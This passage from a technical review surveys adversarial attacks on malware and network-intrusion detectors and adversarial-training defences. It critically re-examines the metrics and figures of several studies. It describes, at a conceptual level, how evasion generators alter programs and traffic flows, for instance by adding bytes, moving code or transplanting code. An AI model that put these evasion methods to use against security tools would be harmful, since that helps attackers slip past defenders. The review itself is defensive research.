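The detector BBDnn with random deletion ranks 22nd of 30 when speed is included in the combined score, but fourth when it is left out. Its speed score of 0.05 corresponds to about 3 seconds per file. If t were in minutes instead of seconds, its speed score would be 0.95 and its combined score 0.78, which would also put it in fourth place.

Three seconds may be too slow for a laptop that checks every download but acceptable for a service that examines a few suspicious files. No single weighting suits both, and Ponte and colleagues provide an online tool for changing the weights. They defend the equal weighting partly on the grounds that the agreement among the four rankings is statistically significant, but that agreement is modest. Their coefficient of 0.48 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.31 between pairs of rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

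Alatawi proposes a different combined score for network detectors, the Robustness Index. It uses a test set with benign flows, ordinary attacks and altered attacks:

RI = (balanced accuracy + macro-F1 − attack success rate + 1) / 3

Balanced accuracy averages the share of attacks and the share of benign flows that are classified correctly, and macro-F1 averages the F1-scores for the two classes. Missing fewer altered attacks improves a detector's index in two ways, since those attacks also count towards the first two terms.

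The index gives a useless detector a surprisingly good score. On Alatawi's test set, a detector that flagged every flow would have a balanced accuracy of 0.50, a macro-F1 of 0.23 and an attack success rate of zero, giving it an index of 0.58. Linear discriminant analysis, which detects some attacks and does not flag most benign flows, would get about 0.54 by the same calculation. The average for the 15 undefended detectors was 0.68. Alatawi recommends reporting the index alongside the separate measures, and in this example only the separate measures would show the false alarms.

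### How often studies check for realism

Published studies would be easier to assess if researchers all reported the same checks. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of methods for generating adversarial samples from tabular data, such as flow records, loan applications and medical data. They judged the studies on eight criteria: success rate, efficiency, transfer between models, feasibility, preservation of meaning, plausibility, awareness of defences, and whether the dataset suits the purpose.

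Feasibility, preserved meaning and plausibility largely overlap with the domain constraints and formal conditions for realistic samples, and they also apply outside security. For example, changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application is feasible, but it may change the correct decision. In that case, a change in the model's decision would not be an error.

The review covers studies that introduce or apply generators, and excludes those that mainly test defences or compare models using established generators. Several recent comparisons of intrusion detectors therefore fall outside its scope. Five of them, all from 2026, show how far such checks usually go:

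| Study | What the generator altered | Rules on the altered samples | Traffic sent or programs run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponte and colleagues | Program files | File-format rules | None reported |
| Atif and Ali | Flow features | No negative values, whole-number counts, one limit on byte counts, fixed categories | No |
| Nassiri and colleagues | Flow features | Values within the observed range | No |
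| Alatawi | Flow features | No network rules reported | No |
| Raj and colleagues | Flow features | Perturbation budget only | No |

None of the five studies reports running traffic on a network or producing a working altered program. The selection is too small to give a rate for the whole field, but the result is consistent with Kozák and colleagues' earlier review of malware studies and Verkerken and colleagues' earlier review of network studies.

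A test without these checks can still be informative if the researchers limit their conclusion. Nassiri and colleagues let their generator change every feature. They describe the result as "model-space vulnerability" and do not claim that anyone could send the altered flows. They tested XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. The foundation models are pre-trained and classify a new row by comparing it with labelled examples supplied at the same time.

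The study also compared the generator with random changes of the same maximum size. On CIC-IDS2017, the generator changed TabICL's verdict 35 percentage points more often than random changes did at the smallest budget, but less than one point more often at the largest. At the largest budget, TabICL was sensitive to any disturbance, and searching for a good direction added almost nothing. For XGBoost on N-BaIoT, the generator still had a clear advantage at the largest budget, changing 64.7% of verdicts compared with 26.1% for random changes. These figures may differ from the evasion rate for attacks because they count any changed verdict, and the definition does not exclude benign flows that became false alarms.

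### Weak generators and unrealistic generators

A low evasion rate can mean that a detector is strong or that the generator failed to find alterations that would have worked. A high rate can mean that the detector is weak or that the generator relied on alterations no attacker could make. To separate these errors, let A be the number of attacks that the tester counts as evading although no realistic alteration would achieve this. Let B be the number that could realistically evade but that the tester does not count. Then, among the D attacks detected before alteration,

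measured evasion rate − true evasion rate = (A − B) / D

Suppose that a detector catches 100 attacks and that 40 of them could realistically evade it. Three invented generators give very different pictures:

| Generator | Real evasions counted | Impossible evasions counted (A) | Real evasions missed (B) | Measured rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but realistic | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10% | 40% |
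| Strong but unrealistic | 40 | 50 | 0 | 90% | 40% |
| Weak and unrealistic | 15 | 25 | 25 | 40% | 40% |

The last generator's percentage is right only by accident, because its two errors cancel out. A tester who discarded its impossible samples would remove just one of those errors and report 15%, which is less accurate.

Raj and colleagues provide an example of a detector that may look weak because of unrealistic alterations. Their random forest classified 99.98% of flows correctly before alteration and 26.8% after the smallest one. They conclude that forests are brittle and recommend a model they call a convolutional network, which kept 95.5% accuracy under the same budget. (By their own description, its layers are fully connected, so it is an ordinary feed-forward network.)

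Benign flows made up 26.9% of the test set. A detector that labelled every flow benign would therefore have had almost exactly the same accuracy as the forest under attack, and a weighted F1-score of 0.11, close to the published 0.12. The forest had probably stopped separating the classes at all. The generator could slightly shift every feature, including codes for the protocol and the flow's identifier, which should only take certain values. Because a forest classifies flows by comparing their features with thresholds, many impossible values at once could send a flow down branches that no real flow would reach.

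Raj and colleagues say in their methods that an attacker could plausibly make changes of this size, but say in their limitations that the alterations would produce broken packets. In Zaro's more constrained test, the random forest was among the most robust models. This comparison makes the advice to avoid random forests hard to justify, but it does not prove that unrealistic alterations caused the collapse, because the data and budgets also differed.

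The published counts in that study also need checking. The table describing the dataset lists 6,380 password-guessing flows, but the test set, supposedly a fifth of the data, contains 7,418. The text gives a total of 37,089 such flows, which fits the test set, so the table is probably wrong. The study also presents a score as an estimate of the smallest change that fools a model, but the published formula calculates the average distance between flows of the same class and does not use the model.

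EXE-Bench has the opposite problem of undercounting evasions where its generator was weakest. It may have missed many evasions of the certifiable detectors because it tested them with transferred samples, and it could not have found any evasions of BBDnn by adding content outside the part of the file that BBDnn reads. Using the same generator for every model does not make these errors equal, so the benchmark can still rank the models wrongly.

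Atif and Ali's results are neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness, although they call them an upper bound. They reason that real attackers may be unable to make some of the alterations, but in that case the detectors could be more robust than the results suggest. They also point out that their generator moved every attack towards the same average benign flow, and that aiming for a benign flow similar to each attack would probably work better. A stronger search could therefore find evasions that theirs missed, which would show the detectors to be less robust.

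## Experiments with adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered attacks, correctly labeled, to a detector's training data. It needs far more samples than a test does, so developers have good reason to use the fastest generators, which are usually the least realistic. A traffic flow that could not occur on any network is poor evidence that an attacker can evade a detector, but training on it might still make the detector harder to evade. Experiments on this question had opposite results for botnet traffic and Windows malware.

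### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce its loss, L, which measures how wrong its outputs are. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst permitted alteration of each example. Dyrmishi and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training example with the correct label y, E is the average over the training data, and S is the set of permitted alterations. The generator performs the inner maximisation by searching for the alteration to x that makes the model's prediction most wrong. The outer minimisation then adjusts the model to classify the altered example correctly.

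Suppose an attack has three permitted alterations, A, B and C, and the detector gives them maliciousness scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The generator picks C, and training raises C's score. But the same update also shifts the other scores, and B's might fall to 0.3, making B the new weak point.

Continuous adversarial training generates new samples against the current model throughout training, so it can find weaknesses that appear only as the model changes. For a neural network, this takes about 8 to 10 times as much computing as ordinary training. One-off retraining generates samples against the original model, adds them to the data and trains again. It could miss those weaknesses, but it works with any type of model, including decision trees. Adversarial fine-tuning saves time by training a network on ordinary data first and using adversarial samples only in the final passes.

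Early work on malware relied on retraining. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) introduced the min-max approach for a classifier that represents a program as a list of yes-or-no features. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) compared four defences on Android data and found that all except adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images. It also cites an earlier experiment in which adding more than 100 adversarial samples made a malware classifier easier to evade.

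### Botnet traffic

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training a detector on unrealistic adversarial samples could protect it against a realistic generator. For botnet traffic, they generated the realistic samples with FENCE, which changes one influential feature and then adjusts the related features to keep the flow data consistent. They generated the unrealistic samples with PGD, a standard method that takes many small gradient steps without enforcing the rules of the domain. All the FENCE samples satisfied the known constraints, and none of the PGD samples did.

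The researchers trained neural networks on traffic from three botnets, using continuous adversarial training with one of the two generators. They then attacked every network with FENCE, using 100 search steps instead of the five in training. Robust accuracy is the share of altered attacks that the detector still classifies correctly.

| Botnet | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, PGD or FENCE training | ROC area, ordinary | ROC area, PGD | ROC area, FENCE |
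|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.966 |
| Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.596 |
| Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 0.800 | 0.788 | 0.719 |

(The areas are for unaltered traffic. The paper's text gives a slightly lower robust accuracy in places, such as 99.70%.)

The unrealistic samples gave as much protection as the realistic ones and did less harm to performance on unaltered traffic. The Neris detector provides the clearest evidence because it worked well on unaltered traffic and failed completely against FENCE. The Rbot detector was not much better than guessing, which would give an area under the curve of 0.5.

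The ROC areas do not show whether the hardened networks also raised more false alarms at the threshold used. Answering that would require each network's false-positive rate at that threshold. FENCE works on flow features, so the experiment shows protection against consistent flow records, not against traffic sent over a network.

### Windows malware

For malware, the realistic generator was AIMED, which edits program files with a genetic algorithm and runs the results in a sandbox to check that they still work. Dyrmishi and colleagues altered 1,500 malware files with AIMED and three generators that need less computation. These were PGD and two versions of MoEvA2, a genetic search over feature values, with and without domain constraints. The researchers then retrained the detector, a random forest, once with each set of samples.

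| Samples added to training | Samples that obeyed the known constraints | Accuracy on unaltered files | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with constraints | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

Only the AIMED samples helped, cutting the evasion rate from about 24% to 5% without reducing accuracy on ordinary files. The small differences among the other rows could easily be chance, since the test used about 1,000 malware files. Obeying the known constraints made no difference, so consistent feature values were not enough to make a sample useful for training.

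The researchers then increased the number of unrealistic samples from 1,500 to 6,000, and robust accuracy stayed about the same. They conclude that if unrealistic samples do not help on a small scale, they never will. The experiment is too small to support that conclusion, since it only quadrupled the number of samples, and PGD could have made more than 30 million in the time that AIMED took to make 1,500. Still, the flat trend gives little reason to expect that more samples of the same kind would help.

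AIMED supplied both the training and test samples for the 95.24% result, so the forest may have learned to recognise the kinds of changes AIMED makes rather than altered malware in general. In a separate experiment on text classifiers, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on samples from one realistic generator protected against another, but they did not repeat that test for malware.

### Why cheap samples helped in only one case

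Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the unrealistic samples resembled the realistic ones. They compared the direction and size of the alterations and the features affected. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two alterations push a sample the same way in feature space and 0 if the directions are unrelated. They measured size by dividing the distance a sample moved by its distance from the nearest correctly classified benign example.

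| Comparison | Botnet traffic | Windows malware |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity of cheap and realistic alterations | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Average relative size, cheap | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Average relative size, realistic | 0.09 to 0.54 | 42.26 |

In the botnet case, both generators made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. In the malware case, PGD changed almost every feature slightly, while MoEvA2 changed only features related to byte frequencies. AIMED changed those features and many that record which system functions a program imports.

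AIMED's average of 42.26 may be misleading. The paper lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for constrained MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02. The MoEvA2 figures are impossible together, because 1,500 non-negative values with an average of 0.02 can have a standard deviation of about 1 at most. The 629.34 probably belongs to AIMED. If so, a few very large values account for most of AIMED's average, and its typical alteration may have been much smaller.

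The explanation is plausible, but the two cases also differed in other ways. The botnet detectors were neural networks trained continuously, and PGD used their own gradients. The malware detector was a forest retrained once, and because a forest has no usable gradients, PGD used those of a separate neural network. Any of these differences could have made the PGD malware samples less useful. Training the same type of model in the same way on both kinds of data would help separate the causes.

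### The cost of realistic samples

Across the whole study, including the text classifiers, realistic generators took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per sample as the unrealistic generator for the same task. AIMED took about 19 hours to produce 1,500 samples, while PGD took three seconds. Nineteen hours is manageable for one-off retraining, but continuous training would require generating new samples repeatedly as the model changed.

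Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, estimated the cost of doing so with real programs. Their detector, a component of a commercial antivirus product, reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox. Their method, AutoRobust, trains a reinforcement-learning agent to alter malware until it evades the detector, retrains the detector on the results, and repeats the cycle 15 times. Each cycle involves 50,000 to 200,000 alterations. If every alteration requires a sandbox run of 150 seconds, then

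total time in hours = alterations per cycle × 15 × 150 / 3,600

The result is between 31,250 and 125,000 hours, and the researchers give an average of seven years on their equipment. These figures assume one run at a time. With 140 sandboxes working in parallel and no delays, seven years would shrink to about 18 days.

They avoided the problem by editing the reports instead of the programs, which took 45 hours. First they listed the edits that a real program could cause. For instance, malware can make extra requests to the operating system, so the agent could add entries to the report but not delete any. When the agent changed a file name, it did so throughout the report. Defenders can take this shortcut because, unlike attackers, they need only the features that a working sample would have, not the sample itself.

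With up to 1,000 edits per report, a newly trained agent evaded the original detector 73.8% of the time. Gradient-based adversarial training reduced this only to 72.2%, but AutoRobust reduced it to zero. With up to 2,000 edits, the rates were 80.2% for the original detector, 71.8% after gradient-based training and 1.6% after AutoRobust. Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99% throughout.

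The result supports Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that the choice of alterations matters more than the space in which the generator works. But the malware came from only three families and ran without a network connection. The researchers also checked their edits on only a few real program runs. They prove that a detector's robustness equals one minus the success rate of the best possible agent. A trained agent may fall short of the best possible, so a success rate of zero in a test does not prove that evasion is impossible.

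### Protection against other types of alteration

Lucas, Pai and colleagues used altered program files to train neural networks that read a program's bytes directly (*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, 2023). They tested three ways of altering the files: replacing instructions with equivalent ones, moving pieces of code, and adding bytes to the end of the file. At the speed reported in earlier work, replacing instructions alone would have taken about 31 years for one pass through the training data. The researchers made the software up to 16 times faster, stopped each search early, and spread the work over more than 140 processes on 13 servers. One pass then took between one and ten days.

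The training samples had to target the model's weaknesses, but they did not have to be the strongest available, so the search for them could stop early with little loss of protection. The code-moving generator succeeded 90% of the time against the original model. Its success rate fell to 30% after the model was trained on samples from a single search pass, and to 9% after training on samples from ten passes, although the test allowed the generator 200 passes. Training on random changes of the same type reduced the rate only to 78%.

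A 2024 follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, compares the best models from the earlier work with a faster method called GreedyBlock. GreedyBlock overwrites blocks of bytes with values chosen to mislead the model, without trying to keep the program working. It also hides random parts of the input during training, which makes the model less likely to rely on a few bytes. The first three columns of figures show how often each generator succeeded at the largest file-size increase tested.

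| Training samples | Instruction changes | Moved code | Added bytes | Unaltered malware detected | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Instruction changes | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Moved code | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Added bytes | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

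(Detection is at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The limit on file size does not apply to instruction changes. Computing time adds up the work of all processors, and for the first four training methods it covers only generating the samples.)

Each type of training protected best against its own type of alteration, and the protection did not always extend to other types. Training on instruction changes left the model almost as vulnerable to added bytes as before. The evasion rate was 7% for further instruction changes but 94% for added bytes, so a developer who tested the model only with instruction changes would have missed this weakness.

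Training on GreedyBlock's samples gave the best overall protection, even though the samples were broken programs. This seems to contradict the malware result of Dyrmishi and colleagues, but GreedyBlock's designers had deliberately imitated two of the test generators, which also insert misleading bytes in continuous blocks. The result therefore fits the view that a training sample need not work as a program as long as it resembles the alterations the detector will face.

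The GreedyBlock model's lead is probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers trained 375 such models with different settings and picked the most robust one with the same 100 malware files used for the figures in the table, so some of its advantage may be due to luck. Testing all those models took several months, which are not counted in the 11 days.

### Testing with an unfamiliar generator

A hardened detector may have learned to recognise one generator's samples without becoming harder to evade in general. Fresh samples from that generator cannot reveal this, because they follow the same patterns as the training data. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore trained a new agent from scratch against the hardened detector, so that it could find weaknesses that remained or that the training had created. But the new agent used the same list of edits, so a thorough test also needs a generator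 that searches differently or can make other edits.

*REPLICANT* includes tests of this sort for Android malware. The researchers hardened seven classifiers in two ways, each with 15 rounds of attack and retraining. One version used samples from REPLICANT's reinforcement-learning agent. The other used the greedy generator from Pierazzi and colleagues' Android experiment, which always adds whichever piece of code lowers the detector's score most. Both generators drew on the same collection of code from benign apps. The researchers then attacked every hardened classifier with both generators, which had full access to the models.

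| Hardened with | Average success of REPLICANT | Average success of the greedy generator |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy generator | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Testing a hardened detector only with the generator used to harden it can be misleading. After a random forest was hardened with the greedy generator, that generator evaded it only 7.8% of the time, but REPLICANT evaded it 77.4% of the time. Hardening with REPLICANT did not always protect against the greedy generator either. One neural network hardened with REPLICANT missed 18.2% of REPLICANT's samples and 51.2% of the greedy generator's.

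The paper attributes REPLICANT's advantage to the variety of its samples. The greedy generator always makes the same choices and reuses a small set of alterations. REPLICANT's agent tries many combinations while it learns, and all the successful ones go into the training data. This explanation may be right, but REPLICANT may also have done better because its agent supplied more samples.

New alterations raised evasion rates far more than a new search method did. In a further experiment, the researchers hardened the classifiers using only half of the available code fragments. REPLICANT evaded them 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% when it could use the full collection. For the classifiers hardened with the greedy generator, the evasion rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. Adversarial training had made the detectors resistant to particular additions, and most of that protection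 disappeared when the attacker could use others.

These are rates of predicted evasion. REPLICANT calculates how each code fragment changes an app's features, so it can search without building every app. When Scano and colleagues repaired and ran the earlier greedy generator, which also transplants code, some of its apps no longer behaved like the originals. The evasion rates may therefore be lower than published if only apps that keep their original behavior are counted.

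### Ordinary performance and change over time

The hardened Android classifiers did worse on unaltered apps at first. Their average F1-score in the first month after training was 74.8 out of 100 with REPLICANT samples and 77.3 with greedy samples, compared with 80.4 for the ordinary classifiers. One classifier dropped from 78.7 to 60.8. Over three years, however, the classifiers hardened with REPLICANT samples averaged 29.5, slightly better than the ordinary classifiers' 26.7. Both scores are poor because apps and malware had changed so much since the training data was collected.

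The usual remedy is to update the classifier regularly with newly labelled apps. The researchers did this every month, choosing the 400 apps with the least certain predictions for each classifier. They also tried adding new adversarial samples to each update.

| Training and updates | Average F1-score over three years | Average success of REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
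| Ordinary training, monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training, monthly updates with new adversarial samples | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Updating a hardened classifier with ordinary apps alone gradually removed some of its protection. Adding adversarial samples to the updates preserved most of that protection and lowered the F1-score only slightly.

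The very low success rates in this table depend on an attacker who never adapts. The researchers trained REPLICANT's agent during the original period and did not update it during the test. Against hardened classifiers that were not updated either, this agent succeeded 0.1% of the time, while agents with full access to the hardened models averaged 9.9% in the earlier test. The tests covered different periods, but the gap suggests that much of the apparent robustness came from using an outdated attacker.

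### Detectors that are robust by design

A developer can also build a detector so that certain alterations cannot help an attacker. The certifiable detectors in EXE-Bench offer guarantees for alterations up to a certain size. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, restrict the types of change an attacker can make, but not their size.

Their method uses features that the attacker can increase but not decrease. For example, someone without a program's source code can easily make it import more functions but cannot easily remove the ones it needs. The classifier is monotonic, which means that its maliciousness score never falls when a feature rises. If an attacker turns program P into P′, then every feature of P′ is at least as high as before, so

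f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P))

where φ computes the features and f gives the score. A program that was above the detection threshold must stay above it, however many changes the attacker makes.

Many standard features are fragile. For example, an attacker can lower the share of a file made up of one byte value by adding other bytes. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features by hand. They also tested the standard EMBER features and ERDALT, a method that learns from adversarial samples how to combine fragile features into more stable ones. Each test applied eight published attacks to 200 malware files that the detector had caught. The last column shows the share of files that none of the attacks disguised.

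| Detector | Features | ROC area | Files still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 0.762 | 100% |
| Monotonic neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 0.690 | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| Random forest | EMBER | 0.962 | 81.0% |
| Random forest | EMBER, fragile features removed | 0.952 | 100% |
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 0.975 | 75.0% |
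| ERDALT neural network | EMBER, recombined | 0.930 | 96.0% |

The guarantee applies only to the two monotonic detectors with hand-picked features, and it comes with much worse detection. The forest without fragile features also scored 100% in testing, but with no evasions in 200 files, its true evasion rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Adversarial training on the EMBER features stopped roughly 95% of attacks and left the forest and boosted trees with areas under the ROC curve of about 0.976.

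The loss of accuracy may not be inevitable. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier with suitably processed features, so a good robust detector, if one exists, has a monotonic form. The proof does not give a practical way to find it. ERDALT tries to learn the processing from examples, and its guarantee holds only if those examples cover every change an attacker could make.

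Even a full guarantee holds only for the changes on its permitted list. Attackers who have the source code could remove imported functions or rewrite the program, which the proof does not cover. REPLICANT's detectors failed in a similar way when the generator gained new code fragments. But a developer who relies on a proof has to state its assumptions in advance, so a later reader can check whether they still hold.

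### The argument for a simpler model

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that some network detectors may not need adversarial training at all. In about 2,200 experiments on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, they varied the number of layers in a neural network, the number of features, and the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. Gradient-based generators succeeded more often against deeper networks and, in general, against networks with more features. ReLU, a common activation function that outputs zero for any negative input, gave the lowest success rates.

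The recommended model has one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU activation. It took eight seconds to train and had an F1-score of 0.995 on ordinary traffic. At the largest budget, generated samples evaded it less than 30% of the time. They evaded deeper ReLU networks that had undergone adversarial training and used all 123 features more than 50% of the time. Deep networks with other activation functions had the same training, but the samples evaded them almost every time.

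This is a useful warning against hardening a needlessly complicated model, but it does not show that adversarial training is unnecessary. The comparison changed the depth, the number of features and the training method together. A shallow network with 30 features and adversarial training might have done better still, but the paper does not report one. The budget also favoured the smaller model because it limited the change to each feature, not the total change. A generator that changed all 123 features to the limit could move a sample about twice as far overall as one that changed 30.

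The small network was also less secure than its evasion rate suggests, because alterations that did not change its classification often greatly reduced its confidence. If an operator raised the alarm threshold to reduce false positives, some of those attacks would go undetected.

elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. Where a unit outputs zero, its gradient is zero too, so the generator gets little information about which way to move. This makes evading samples harder to find by following gradients, but it does not remove them. All three generators in the study relied on gradients. A black-box search, or samples transferred from a network with a different activation function, would show whether the shallow model resists evasion or only hides the directions that lead to it.
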